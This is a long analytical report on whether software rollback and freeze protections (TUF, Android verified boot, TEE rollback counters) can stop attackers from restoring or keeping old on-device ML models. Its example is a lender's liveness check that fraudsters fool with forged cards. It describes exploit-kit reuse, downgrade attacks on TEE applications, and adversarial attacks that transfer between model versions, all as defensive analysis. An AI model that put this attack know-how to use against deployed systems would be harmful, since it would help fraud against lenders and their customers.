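Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit, is the closest example of attackers adapting to a fleet whose software keeps changing. It contains five browser attacks, each for a different range of versions, together covering iOS 13 (2019) to iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023). Apple fixed the newest of the five flaws in January 2024, but Google Threat Intelligence Group still saw three attackers use that attack in 2025: a surveillance company's customer in February, a suspected Russian espionage group that summer, and a Chinese criminal group at the end of the year, on fake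 financial websites. The kit doesn't work on the latest iOS, so all three depended on people who hadn't updated. The criminals didn't select these people in advance but tried to draw in as many iPhone users as possible and used the kit to find the vulnerable phones.

An attack on old software therefore stays useful for years, and less skilled attackers may gain access to it over time. Acar and colleagues also found that Android devices accumulated up to 50 critical flaws within two years of losing support. Attackers could exploit 89% of these flaws without the user doing anything, and 27% remotely. An outsider who could take over such a phone might not need to fool the liveness model.

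### How quickly attackers follow a fix

Attackers seem to be getting faster, although the newest figures don't isolate the time from patch to attack. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws whose first known attack came in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For 23.43% of the flaws, the first known attack came on or before the day of publication.

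Of the 495 flaws, 30% were more than a year old when the first known attack came. The full version of the analysis, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), lists 56 that were one to two years old, 37 that were two to four and 55 that were more than four. VulnCheck sells information about exploited flaws. A third of its cases involved website management software, so the figures don't describe phones. They do suggest that a version nobody attacks in its first year can still be attacked later.

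*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the security firm Mandiant found a mean time to exploit of about −7 days in 2025. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The mean can be negative because it includes zero-days, so it doesn't measure how long a device that is late to update has before someone exploits a known flaw.

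Counts of zero-days cannot show whether attackers aim at devices that lag, because by definition they leave out flaws that attackers first used after a patch. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) recorded 90 zero-days in 2025, 15 of them in mobile operating systems. It also reports that the time between the disclosure of known flaws and their wide use by several groups is shrinking, at least among espionage groups linked to China. Attackers can use the same flaw both before and after a patch. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the July 2025 patches, and three more began using it afterwards.

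### How far the comparison holds for models

In both cases the old version can still be attacked. An attacker can therefore keep one attack for each retired model, as Coruna's developers did for each range of iOS versions, and use whichever one fits.

New versions can also inherit old weaknesses. Of the 41 zero-days in Google's review of 2022, 17 were variants of flaws that were already public, often because the vendor had blocked one route to the flaw without removing its cause. Attacks on models can similarly transfer from one version to the next. If a lender trains version 2 to reject one particular set of forged cards, version 2 may still accept slightly different ones.

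A software patch can also make devices that haven't installed it easier to attack, because attackers can compare the code before and after, find the few lines that changed and work out how to exploit the flaw. Retraining a model from scratch changes nearly all of its weights at once, so comparing the old and new weights should reveal little about any particular weakness.

This is reasoning, not an experimental result, and it is less reassuring for the lender than it might seem. The attacker could compute an attack on version 1 from the day they extracted it, without needing a hint. They could also run both models on the same pictures and look for those that only the old one accepts. If the lender retrained its model to stop a specific kind of forgery, those pictures might show which kind.

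The rewards differ too. Breaking into a phone can give access to messages, passwords and cryptocurrency, which is why surveillance companies and criminals pay for kits like Coruna, while fooling a liveness check gets the attacker one loan at a time. Fewer people are therefore likely to maintain a library of attacks on old versions of one lender's model, although each attack should cost far less to make than a full iPhone exploit.

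### Cases in which someone chose an old version

None of the attacks described so far involved someone choosing an old machine-learning model because it was easier to fool. The idea that attackers would do this is an inference from how they treat software. Two incidents come closer, and in both the people responsible controlled the device.

In 2017, attackers used an outdated version of Instagram's app to obtain celebrities' contact details, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Instagram API bug to access users’ contact info*. The current version was 12.0.0, but they used 8.5.1, from 2016. They began a password reset in the old app, captured the request it produced and sent it to Instagram's server with the victim's username in it. The server returned the victim's email address and phone number. The attack involved no model, and it worked only because the server still accepted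 the old app's requests. But the attackers chose an old version for what it let them do, and they didn't need any victim to be running it.

The other incident involved the software that enrols people in Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. HuffPost India (2018) reported on a modification that let people skip the fingerprint check on enrolment staff, switched off the location check and made the iris recognition less sensitive and so easier to fool. People sold it over WhatsApp for 2,500 rupees, according to NDTV. Anand Venkatanarayanan, one of the researchers who analysed the modification for HuffPost India, found that its makers had grafted code from older versions with fewer security features onto newer ones, according to The Quint's *Aadhaar Enrolment Database Compromised, UIDAI Dismisses Reports*.

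The authority that runs Aadhaar called the report "completely incorrect and irresponsible", according to Firstpost. Even if the report is right, it doesn't show that an old iris model was restored. The lower sensitivity could come from a more lenient threshold on the same model. The buyers also kept most of the current software and replaced only the parts that blocked them, so a check on the app's version number might well have missed the change.

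## How does software-update security stop an old version from coming back?

A lender's signature on version 1 of its app shows that the lender made the file and that nobody has altered it since. Both facts remain true after version 2 comes out, so a phone that checks only the signature will accept version 1 years later, even if fraudsters have learned to fool it. To refuse the old version, the phone needs a record of which version is newest, kept somewhere an attacker can't change it.

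Developers of ordinary software have worked on this problem for nearly two decades. All the evidence in this section comes from their work on operating systems, apps and other code, and whether it applies to model files is a separate question.

### Attacks that need no forged signature

A rollback attack brings back an older version, while a freeze attack keeps offering the device the version it already has, so it never gets a newer one. A mix-and-match attack combines genuine files that were never released together, such as this month's app and last year's face-detection library.

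A valid signature does not stop an old version from coming back. *Attacks on Package Managers*, from the University of Arizona, explains that a signed list of available software can be months old and still pass the signature check. An attacker needs only the old files and a way to answer the device's update requests.

*A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and BSD computers, and found that all ten were vulnerable to freeze attacks. Package managers usually download from a mirror, a server that holds a copy of the official collection and often belongs to an outside organisation.

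The package managers' other weaknesses depended on which signatures they checked. Pacman, ports and Slaktool checked none, so a mirror's operator could supply any program. YUM and urpmi checked the signature on each package but not the list of packages, so an attacker could offer any mixture of old versions. APT, YaST and APT-RPM checked a signature covering the whole list, so an attacker had to offer all packages as they stood on a single date. None of these three checked whether the list was older than the last one they had received, although the file included its date.

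The researchers also tested how hard it was to become a mirror. They invented a company called Lockdown Hosting and an administrator for it, rented a server for $200 a month, and applied to mirror five popular distributions. All five accepted. They served only genuine, current files, and received requests from military and government computers, among others.

They then used 13 days of requests to their CentOS mirror to estimate what a malicious operator could have done. They assumed that the attacker could exploit 25 outdated package versions, which they chose at random because no good data existed. An attacker who had to serve all packages from a single date would have compromised fewer than 500 computers, while one who could mix versions would have compromised about 900. With the weakest package managers, the number would have been roughly four times that.

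The estimates of 900 and 500 are upper limits because the request logs didn't separate first installations from updates. Most package managers did not let an older package replace an installed one, so a rollback attack on them worked only during a first installation. Phones have the same weakness, since a newly installed app has no earlier version to compare with.

Debian and Ubuntu had a partial defence. They served security fixes from a separate official server, so a mirror couldn't hide them. But popular tools for finding a faster mirror removed that server from the computer's settings. In February 2009, Samuel and Cappos's *Package Managers Still Vulnerable* reported that most major package managers and distributions had begun fixing the problems, but some of the most popular still didn't fully protect their users.

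### How The Update Framework detects old files

Work on The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, began later that year and built on these findings. TUF leaves the software unchanged and adds small signed files, called metadata, that describe it. Four roles sign the metadata, each with its own keys, so someone who steals one key can't take over the whole system.

| Role | What it signs | What this helps to stop |
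|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that each role may use | Continued trust in a stolen or retired key |
| Targets | The size and hash (a fingerprint) of each software file | Substitution of a different file |
| Snapshot | The version number of every targets file | Mix-and-match and rollback attacks |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the latest snapshot | Freeze and rollback attacks |

Every metadata file has a version number and an expiry date. A device checking for an update follows these steps and stops if any of them fails.

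1. It notes the time and downloads any new root files, one version at a time. Both the old keys and the new ones must have signed each root file, so a device that has been off for a year can follow the chain to the current keys.
2. It downloads the timestamp file. A version number lower than the stored one indicates a rollback attack, and a past expiry date indicates a possible freeze attack.
3. It downloads the snapshot, whose hash and version must match the timestamp file. No version number in the snapshot may be lower than before, and no targets file may have disappeared from the list.
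4. It downloads the targets file and checks it against the snapshot.
5. It downloads the software and compares it with the hash in the targets file.

Steps 3 and 4 prevent an attacker from mixing old and new files, because the snapshot specifies which targets files belong together. If an attacker pairs last year's targets file with this month's snapshot, the targets file fails the version check even though both signatures are genuine.

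The expiry date limits a freeze attack. An attacker who controls the connection can keep sending the same timestamp file only until it expires. *Tool release metadata v1*, from the financial-industry open-source group FINOS, sets maximum lifetimes of 24 hours for the timestamp and 7 days for the snapshot. An attacker could therefore hide a new release for about a day before the updater reported a problem.

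In return, a server has to sign a new timestamp every day, even if nothing has changed, and if it breaks down, every device reports a possible attack. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from a project for signing open-source software, calls this regular re-signing by far the most controversial part of TUF and says it addresses a fairly narrow threat. That seems right for the lending app, because many phones take weeks or months to update even when nobody interferes. Cutting a possible freeze from a week to a day would make little difference to the fleet.

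The Update Framework (TUF) can detect that an update is missing, but it can't deliver one through a connection that an attacker blocks. Its *Security* page requires only that a device recognise when there may be updates it couldn't get. The developer decides how the app responds, and an app that ignores the error keeps using the old version.

The version checks also depend on the device's record of the versions it has already received. Go's vulnerability database lists a flaw in go-tuf, a TUF client, that left it open to rollback attacks until version 0.3.0. According to Vulners' *OSV:CVE-2022-29173*, the client ignored its stored metadata and compared each new version number with zero, so every version passed.

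An attacker who has stolen signing keys can use version numbers to block genuine updates. If the newest snapshot is number 40, the attacker can publish number 1,000,000, and every device that accepts it will treat the genuine number 41 as a rollback. TUF calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover, the operator replaces the stolen keys through a new root file. Devices then delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files so that they can accept the genuine version numbers again.

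That recovery is possible because TUF keeps its records as ordinary files. TUF is designed to defend against an attacker who can tamper with downloads, but a loan applicant who controls the phone may also be able to delete those files, restore an old copy or set the clock back to before the expiry date.

Uptane is a standard that adapts TUF for cars and keeps TUF's four roles. A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, and a genuine release for one can still be wrong if it doesn't fit the releases on the others. Each car therefore reports a list of the software running on all its units, and a second repository, the director, uses the list to choose what that car should install. In full verification, a unit accepts a file only if the director's instructions agree with the main repository's signed records. Uptane's threat model includes attacks that block an update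 or take control of a unit or the whole car.

### Version records on the device

A phone has to keep its record of software versions out of reach of someone who has already broken in, so that they can't restore old software. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* explains that an attacker whose access would otherwise end when the phone restarts could install an older, weaker version of Android and restart into it, gaining permanent control and switching off updates.

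Android Verified Boot, which checks the operating system before the phone runs it, prevents this with a number called a rollback index. Each system image (a complete copy of one part of the system) contains one, and the manufacturer raises it after fixing security flaws. The phone stores the index as well, and according to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0*, it starts an image only if

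image's index ≥ stored index

for every part of the system that has one. The stored index is in tamper-evident storage, which means that the bootloader, the program that starts Android, can detect any change made from inside Android.

This also determines how long the spare slot on a two-slot phone remains useful. In the project's illustration, slot A holds images with indexes 42 and 101, and slot B holds newer ones with 43 and 103. While the stored indexes are 42 and 101, the phone can start from either slot. Once they rise to 43 and 103, it can't start from slot A. If the phone raised them before anyone knew that slot B worked, a faulty update could leave it with nothing to start from. While it waits, the old version remains available.

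XDA Developers' *Android Oreo’s rollback protection required on phones launching with Android Pie* reported that rollback protection became compulsory for phones launching with Android 9. The Android Open Source Project's *9.10. Device Integrity* required it for the parts of storage that Android uses, but only recommended it for components with their own firmware, such as the modem and camera. Phones already on sale could be exempt if a software update couldn't add the feature.

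### A phone with counter 7 and a signed version 5

A rollback counter is a stored number that can only increase. The trusted execution environment (TEE) is the isolated part of the processor that handles tasks such as fingerprint matching and payments, and it can use a separate counter for each of its applications. *Spill the TeA* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024) describes how these counters work in OP-TEE, an open-source TEE.

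Suppose a phone's counter for its fingerprint application is 7, and someone tries to load version 5 of that application. The manufacturer signed version 5 three years ago, and the signature is still valid. The phone then compares the version number with the counter and rejects the file because 5 is less than 7. The table shows what happens with other files.

| File offered | Result | Counter afterwards |
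|---|---|---|
| Genuine version 5 | Refused, because 5 < 7 | 7 |
| Version 5 with its number changed to 8 | Refused, because the signature no longer matches | 7 |
| Genuine version 7 | Loaded | 7 |
| Genuine version 8 | Loaded | 8 |

The attacker could try to lower the counter instead. OP-TEE can keep the counter in a protected area of the phone's memory chip. The TEE and the chip share a secret key that Android can't read, and each message between them includes a code computed with that key. An attacker without the key can't send a valid instruction to set the counter to 4. Repeating an old instruction doesn't work either, because the chip also counts the TEE's writes.

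Some processors use hardware fuses for the same purpose. A fuse is a bit that the phone can change from 0 to 1 but never back. If each increase uses one fuse, a processor with 32 fuses can raise its counter 32 times. Neither the owner nor the manufacturer can undo an increase, even by resetting the phone, so a fast-forward mistake would be permanent.

These numbers can differ from the release numbers that customers see. If the manufacturer fixes a flaw but leaves the new file's number at 7, the phone accepts both the fixed file and the flawed one. The counter works only if someone remembers to raise the number, and the check doesn't warn them if they forget.

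The counter also doesn't help a phone that hasn't updated. A phone that last loaded version 5 has a counter of 5 and will keep loading version 5 until it receives something newer. Rollback protection stops devices from returning to older versions but doesn't shorten the update lag *D*, so it doesn't change the adoption curve *S*(*t*).

### Android's check on app versions

Android has a weaker check for ordinary apps. Every app package contains a whole number called the version code. According to Android Developers' *Version your app*, Android won't install a package whose code is lower than that of the version already on the phone. Developers have to raise the number with each release.

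The check compares against the installed app, so it no longer applies once the owner deletes that app. Bayton's *Resolve app install errors*, a guide for companies that manage Android phones, explains that the existing app must be removed before an older version can be installed. The loan applicant can do this in a few minutes. Deleting the app normally deletes its saved data too, including any record it kept of the newest version so far.

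An owner can't fully delete an app that comes as part of the system, so Android needs a different limit on how far back those apps can go. Esper, which sells device-management software, reports that a flaw let people return a system app to a version older than the one the phone came with. Android's May 2023 security update fixed the flaw, so people can now go back only as far as the factory version, however old it is.

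### How often manufacturers raise the counter

Busch and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether manufacturers use rollback counters. They studied trusted applications, the programs that run inside the TEE. On most phones, these programs are signed files in Android's ordinary storage, and the TEE loads them when needed. Someone who controls Android can therefore put an old file there and have the TEE load it. An old copy of a downloaded model would present a similar problem, although the files in the study contain code rather than model weights.

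The researchers chose 51 phone models from Samsung, Oppo, Vivo, Xiaomi and Transsion, which together sold more than 65% of Android phones. They collected 1,330 firmware images, extracted 35,541 trusted applications and read the rollback counter in each file that had one. They also searched conference talks, security blogs and manufacturers' bulletins for known flaws, and matched 37 of them to applications in the collection. If a manufacturer had fixed a flaw without raising the counter, a phone could still load the flawed version.

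The study found 190 counter increases, all on Samsung phones. Only 22 of them blocked a version with a publicly known flaw. On the newest firmware, 29 of the 51 phone models could still load at least one vulnerable application. The next table adds up the results for each manufacturer.

| Manufacturer | Phone models | Counter increases | Vulnerable applications still loadable | Phone models affected |
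|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 22 | 190 | 202 | 16 |
| Xiaomi | 9 | 0 | 63 | 4 |
| Oppo | 9 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Vivo | 7 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| Transsion | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column adds up to 307, but the paper gives the total as 265. The difference of 42 equals the Oppo and Vivo figures combined, so the paper's total probably omits them. With either total, at least 12 vulnerable applications could still be loaded for each one that an increase had blocked.

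The 35,541 figure counts every copy of an application in every firmware image, and only 293 of the applications were distinct. Most copies are probably unchanged from the previous image, so the manufacturer had no reason to raise the counter. Dividing 190 by 35,541 gives about 0.5%, but that is not a measure of how often manufacturers raise the counter.

The table also makes the comparison between manufacturers look clearer than it is. More than half of the firmware images were Samsung's, and researchers have published more about some TEEs than others. Transsion's zero means only that the study matched no known flaw to its phones. Those phones use BeanPod, a TEE whose application format has no rollback counter, so any flaw found later will be hard to block. Xiaomi's phones with MediaTek chips have the same problem. Oppo and Vivo had phones with Kinibi, a TEE that supports rollback counters,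 but never raised the counters.

When Samsung raised a counter to block a known flaw, it did so an average of 99 days after publishing the flaw. That average excludes flaws for which Samsung never raised the counter. The average delay was zero on older Samsung phones with Kinibi and 245 days on later ones with Samsung's own TEE and processor. For one flaw published in August 2019, Samsung did not raise the counter until January 2021.

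### Old files on fully updated phones

The researchers confirmed the results on real phones. On a Galaxy S10 with January 2023 firmware, they loaded old, vulnerable versions of seven applications. The phone rejected an eighth, the only one of the eight whose counter Samsung had raised, so the mechanism worked when Samsung used it. They also loaded five vulnerable applications on a Galaxy S9 and all those they tried on a Xiaomi Redmi 9A. They took control of one old application on the S10 and another on the Redmi.

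Removing a vulnerable application from the firmware didn't stop a phone from loading an old copy. Xiaomi dropped one such application from the Note 11S in mid-2022, but the phone could still load the 2021 version. The application that the researchers took over on the Redmi 9A had never been part of that phone's firmware. They copied it from another model's firmware, and the phone accepted its signature.

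Raising a counter on only some phones can help attackers. In May 2020, Samsung raised the counter for the Galaxy A10's video copy-protection application, a month before disclosing a critical flaw in that application. The S10, A40 and S20 had an application built from the same code, but Samsung never raised their counters. Anyone comparing firmware files could see which application had changed on the A10 and try its old version on the other three. Busch and colleagues recommend raising the counter on every affected model before announcing a flaw.

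The researchers also expected a counter increase by one manufacturer to hint at flaws in another's phones, since Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi share 14 applications from MediaTek, but they found no clear case. Raising counters on a regular schedule would reveal less, because an increase would no longer point to a particular flaw. Samsung does this on the Galaxy S21 and S22, its newest phones in the study.

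Samsung told the researchers that it couldn't add the protection to the older phones they had reported, because the change required a huge update that included its internal infrastructure. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and MediaTek hadn't replied when the paper appeared. The study's most recent data are more than three years old, so some of these manufacturers may have improved.

At least one problem lasted longer. *Not To Be Trusted*, a talk by 0ddc0de, gannimo and Philipp at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, presented an attack on a fully updated Xiaomi Redmi Note 11. Xiaomi's newest firmware contained a corrected version of the application used in the attack, but the phone still accepted the vulnerable version. Busch and colleagues had used the same flaw on the Redmi 9A, so the talk is further evidence about a known problem, not an independent survey.

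Busch and colleagues took over individual applications, while the talk's speakers went on to gain the highest level of control on a phone with the BeanPod TEE. The speakers say most Android devices let attackers choose among old flaws in this way, but the talk's summary gives no count to support that.

### What blocking an old version costs

The check is simple, but few manufacturers use it, partly because they want to be able to go back to older versions themselves. Copperhead's *Verified boot*, documentation from a company that makes a security-focused version of Android, says phone makers are reluctant to raise the counters that protect the earliest stages of startup. They may want to test past releases of the system with older firmware, and a raised counter would prevent that.

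Google didn't use counters for trusted applications on its older Pixel phones with Qualcomm's TEE because it wanted people to be able to install any earlier firmware, according to Busch and colleagues. From the Pixel 6 onwards, Google made these applications part of the signed firmware and stopped the TEE from loading them as separate files. This prevents an attacker from bringing back a single old application on its own, but it also prevents outside companies from supplying their own applications for the TEE.

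Samsung's increases and Android's 2023 fix for system apps each removed a way to return to earlier software. This probably hurts owners most when the new version works badly for them. Someone whose camera app crashes after an update can no longer go back to a version below the limit, even if they would accept its security flaws to get a working camera.

A manufacturer can still bring back old code after raising a counter. If version 8 turns out to be faulty and phones already have a counter of 8, the manufacturer can renumber version 7's code as 9 and sign it again. Every phone then has to download and install it like any other update, so phones that are slow to update will keep the fault for longer. If version 8 was released to fix a security flaw, version 9 brings that flaw back, and every phone will accept it because its number is higher.

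## Do those protections work for model files?

These protections work only partly for model files. For most models, the version number that a phone checks belongs to the app or system image that contains the model, not to the weights. A model that the lender's app downloads separately may have no version number. Documentation from Google, Apple and the model-signing projects covers models directly, as do the measurements of how new models fail. The comparison with ordinary software is an inference from how the checks work.

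### Which check covers which file

| Where the model is | Check against an old version | Who enforces it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| App package | Version code can't be lower than the installed app's | Android | Owner deletes the app and installs an old package |
| Play AI pack, install-time | Follows the app's version code | Android and Google Play | Owner saves the old pack and reinstalls it with the old app |
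| Play AI pack, fast-follow or on-demand | Follows the app's version code | Google Play, on delivery | Someone with full control of the phone swaps the files |
| Apple-hosted asset pack | Server offers only one live version | Apple; the app can also require the latest | Phone hasn't checked yet; developer uploads old weights again |
| File from the developer's server | None, unless the developer writes one | The app | Owner blocks downloads, restores old files or uses the base model |
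| Android system partition | Rollback index; system apps can't go below the factory version | Bootloader and Android | Manufacturer hasn't raised the index; factory version is itself old |
| TEE | Rollback counter | TEE | Manufacturer hasn't raised the counter; weights are outside the signed file |

Android accepts an update if its version code is higher than or equal to the installed app's, according to Google's *How app updates work*. If the lender publishes two builds with the same version code and different models, either can replace the other, so each rotation needs its own code. Newer models also need higher codes than older ones across all app stores, because Android lets one store update an app that came from another if the signing certificates match. If a second store still offers last month's model under a higher code, that model can replace this month's, and Android will treat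 the change as an update.

The check is also meant to protect the app's saved data, which is less than the lender needs. The Android Open Source Project's *Disallow downgrading of non-debuggable packages* explains that an attacker could reinstall a version with known flaws and use them to read that data. Deleting the app wipes the data, so Android then allows the older version. The check therefore protects a customer whose phone someone else has broken into, but not a lender whose applicant deletes the app and installs an older version.

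Because AI packs update with the app, their protection appears to come from the app's version code too. Google says that if the owner installed the app from outside the store and confirms when Play asks, Play updates the app before delivering the pack. But an install-time pack is itself an Android package, so an owner who has saved a complete old release doesn't need Play to deliver anything.

Apple's asset packs depend mainly on the server. Apple gives each upload a higher version number than the last, and an approved version replaces the previous one on the App Store. Apple (2025) said in a conference session that people with older versions of the app also get the replacement. The lender could therefore rotate its model on iPhones that haven't updated the app, as long as the new model works with the old code. Apple's guides describe how the server chooses a version, but they don't mention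 a separate check on the phone that refuses a lower version number.

An app can add its own check. Apple's *AssetPackManager* lists functions that read the local pack's version number, look for updates and require the latest version. An Apple engineer told a developer on the company's forum that an open app can force an update without waiting for the phone's background schedule. If the lender's app did this at the start of every loan application, an outdated model would rarely be a problem on a connected iPhone whose owner hadn't tampered with the app.

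A file from the lender's own server has only the protection the lender builds, such as TUF-style version checks. Deleting the app would erase the app's record of the newest version, and the base model would remain available anyway.

Phone makers have stronger tools for protecting models in the system partition. The bootloader checks the whole image. Android also blocks the installation of older versions of system modules, which are parts of the system that update separately, as source code hosted by the e Foundation shows. The lender can't use either protection for a model in an ordinary app.

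To use a TEE counter, the lender would need an application that the manufacturer had agreed to sign, and the counter would have to cover the weights. If the signed application loaded its weights from ordinary storage without checking them, an owner could keep version 8 of the application and give it version 5 of the model. The manufacturer would also have to raise the counter for each new version, and Busch and colleagues found that most manufacturers don't do this even for known flaws.

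### What a model signature proves

Model signing helps with a different problem, detecting whether somebody has altered the file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has released a tool that signs models of any format or size. The developer can sign with an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, and the hashing method and signature format are the same for all three.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a tool that computes a hash of each file in a model and lists the files' paths and hashes in a manifest, which the developer signs. To verify the model, the recipient recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. If an attacker has changed one weight, the hash of the file containing it no longer matches.

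Signatures are useful when a model passes through several organisations. Google (2025) recommends verifying the signature when a developer uploads a model to a public collection, chooses it for an app or uses it to train another model. The lender could use signatures to check that a supplier's liveness model arrived intact.

A signature doesn't prove that a model file is fresh, meaning that no newer version has replaced it. OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1* is meant to provide "verifiable claims about the integrity and provenance" of models, but an unaltered copy of a retired model still passes both checks.

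The signature format may eventually help more, because OpenSSF said in its launch announcement that it was working to add the model's version and other details. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also describes tamper-proof records about models as a future step, partly to automate the response to a compromised model. Even with a signed version number, the phone would need a protected record of the newest version.

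The lender could add freshness protection by listing the model's hash in TUF metadata. The model signature would then be useful mainly before release, while the file moves between the supplier and the lender.

### Where models differ from ordinary software

Most software releases don't need a higher rollback counter, because the old version is safe enough to keep. A manufacturer can reserve increases for releases that fix a serious flaw. Rotation requires an increase with every release, because each one has to retire the one before, even if it fixes no flaw. The 190 increases that Busch and colleagues found on Samsung phones average fewer than nine per phone model, across all the applications in the TEE. A lender that rotated weekly would need 52 increases a year for a single on-device model.

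Some processors would run out of fuses, because each increase uses one. A set of 32 would last two years and eight months with monthly rotation and about seven months with weekly rotation. A counter in protected storage avoids this limit.

Frequent increases also leave less time to find out whether a new version works. If the lender kept each old model for three days, as Android's AICore can, each phone would hold a retired model about 10% of the time with monthly rotation and 43% with weekly rotation. The lender could delete the old model immediately, but then a phone with a faulty new model would have no earlier version to restore.

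Software rollback protection also assumes that the phone's owner wants the newest safe version and someone else is trying to restore the old one. This fits the shop that checks identity cards. A counter on its phone would stop malware, or an employee without full control of the phone, from restoring the old model. The loan applicant wants the old model and controls the phone, so they can delete the app's version record or alter the app to skip the version check. Even if they can't lower the counter, it applies to only one phone, and they could use another that has never installed the new version.

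Someone who already has the old model doesn't need a rollback. They only have to prevent the update, and they may be able to do that while staying online. Google Play updates only apps that are in the user's library or came with the phone, and Google says users can remove apps from their library. An applicant could remove the app from their library and still submit the loan application online.

Being offline protects ordinary software from attackers who can reach it only over the internet. It doesn't protect the shop's liveness or card-reading model from attacks through the camera, so an offline phone may still accept a forged card from a customer at the counter.

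Rollback protection also doesn't affect copies that the attacker has kept. An old copy of a program can help someone find flaws that the developer never fixed, but once a flaw is completely fixed, attackers can't use it against the updated program. A retired model can still help an attacker compute attacks on its replacement, as Ding and colleagues' combined attack showed, even if every phone blocks the old versions.

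### When the new model is worse

An operator sometimes has a good reason to bring back an old model. A new model can be more accurate on average but still fail for people the old one handled correctly. Researchers call this a negative flip.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, tested whether the same problem affects resistance to attack. They took seven published image classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist small changes to images, and compared every possible replacement of one model by another on 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They attacked the old and new models separately, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, and counted an image as a "robustness negative flip" if the attack failed on the old model but succeeded on the new one.

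Even when the new model was more robust overall, these flips affected roughly 2% to 6% of images. In one replacement, the share of images on which attacks succeeded fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. Of the 2,000 images, 144 became safe and 126 became vulnerable, a net improvement of 18. A lender that looked only at the average would see a slight improvement and miss that some forged cards that used to fail had become easier to disguise.

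Every replacement also caused some new mistakes on unaltered images, even when the new model was more accurate. The researchers then took the replacements that improved both accuracy and robustness and studied the ten with the most robustness flips. These ten made new mistakes on an average of 2.9% of unaltered images. If the lender's new liveness model behaved this way, about 290 of every 10,000 customers would get a wrong answer where the old model had been right. The new model would correct more mistakes than it introduced, but an honest customer it newly rejected could no longer get a loan.

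The figures may not apply to the lending app. The seven models differed in architecture and training method, whereas a lender might change only the weights, and the tests didn't involve faces or identity cards. On the other hand, a model rotated for security may be no more accurate overall to make up for its new mistakes, and monthly rotation could introduce such mistakes 12 times a year.

Angioni and colleagues also tried to reduce the flips by training the new model further on attacked images and penalising it for departing from the old model's outputs where the old model was right. Over the ten replacements, this reduced new mistakes on unaltered images from an average of 2.9% to 1.9%. Robustness flips fell only from 4.9% to 4.7%, and they rose in three of the ten cases. An earlier method, which accounted only for ordinary accuracy, did better on unaltered images but increased robustness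 flips by an average of 11 percentage points. Angioni and colleagues say that their method reduces the problem but doesn't prevent it.

Both methods could also undermine rotation, because they make the new model behave more like the old one, which may help old attacks transfer. Angioni and colleagues computed fresh attacks for each model and didn't measure transfer, so it isn't clear how much protection the lender would lose. The lender might be able to train the new model to copy only the old one's correct answers while still learning different features, but would have to test this by running attacks built on the old version against the new one.

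### Putting the old model back

Suppose version 8 of the lender's app rejects many customers with dark skin or poor cameras, and the lender wants to return to version 7. A phone with strong rollback protection will not install version 7. If the phone made an exception for the lender, a fraudster could install the same file, since its signature and version number would be identical.

On Google Play, the lender can halt version 8 even after releasing it to everyone. Play then offers the previous version to new users and to anyone who hasn't installed version 8, according to Google's *Halting a fully rolled-out release*. Google warns that this may not help much if most users have already updated. Anyone who has updated keeps the faulty version until a release with a higher version code arrives.

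Halting the release also makes a rollback easier. A loan applicant who had version 8 could presumably delete the app and get version 7 from the official store, without having to find an old package elsewhere. The lender couldn't treat the old version as a sign of fraud, because honest new customers would have it too.

To move everyone off version 8, the lender could renumber version 7's weights as version 9, as a manufacturer can do with old code. That release would pass every freshness check:

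| Check | What the phone compares | Result for version 9 with version 7's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model signature | Hashes and the lender's signature | Accepted, because the lender signed the new release |
| Android version code | 9 against 8 | Accepted |
| TUF metadata | New version numbers and expiry dates | Accepted |
| Rollback counter | 9 against 8 | Accepted; counter rises to 9 |

If the lender uploaded the old weights as a new asset pack, Apple's system would automatically give them a new version number. These checks establish only that the release is the lender's latest, so they can pass weights that attackers have already seen.

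In the earlier example fleet, 60% of phones update after 2 days, the others update after 20 days or never, and attackers need 10 days to break each version. Suppose the lender releases version 7 on day 0 and version 8 on day 7, then discovers the fault on day 10 and reissues version 7's weights as version 9. Attackers finish breaking version 7 that same day, so the phones that update after 2 days are exposed as soon as they install version 9 on day 12.

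Weekly rotation would normally keep those phones safe, but now the exposed share of the fleet rises from 40% to 100%. If a new model comes out on day 14, as scheduled, the phones that update promptly install it on day 16, after four days of exposure. If the repair takes until day 31, they are exposed for 21 days. Attackers can reuse every forged card they made for version 7.

The lender could keep a list of the hashes of retired weights and refuse to release any file whose hash is on it. This would catch a straightforward reissue, but converting the same model to another format changes the hash without necessarily removing its weaknesses. A better test would be to save the attacks that worked on old versions and run them against each candidate before release. Version 7's weights would fail this test even if they were given a new version number.

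### An unreleased spare

A safer remedy is to keep a spare model that no customer has received. The lender trains versions 8 and 9 together, releases version 8 and keeps version 9 on its own servers. If version 8 fails, the lender releases version 9. Every phone can accept it because its version number is higher, and attackers have to start over.

In the same example, phones that update promptly would install the spare on day 12, and attackers would break it on day 20. If the next model came out on day 14, those phones would never be exposed. If the lender needed until day 31 to release it, the phones would be exposed for 13 days instead of 21. Unless the lender then trained another spare, a second fault would force it to choose between a broken model and an old one.

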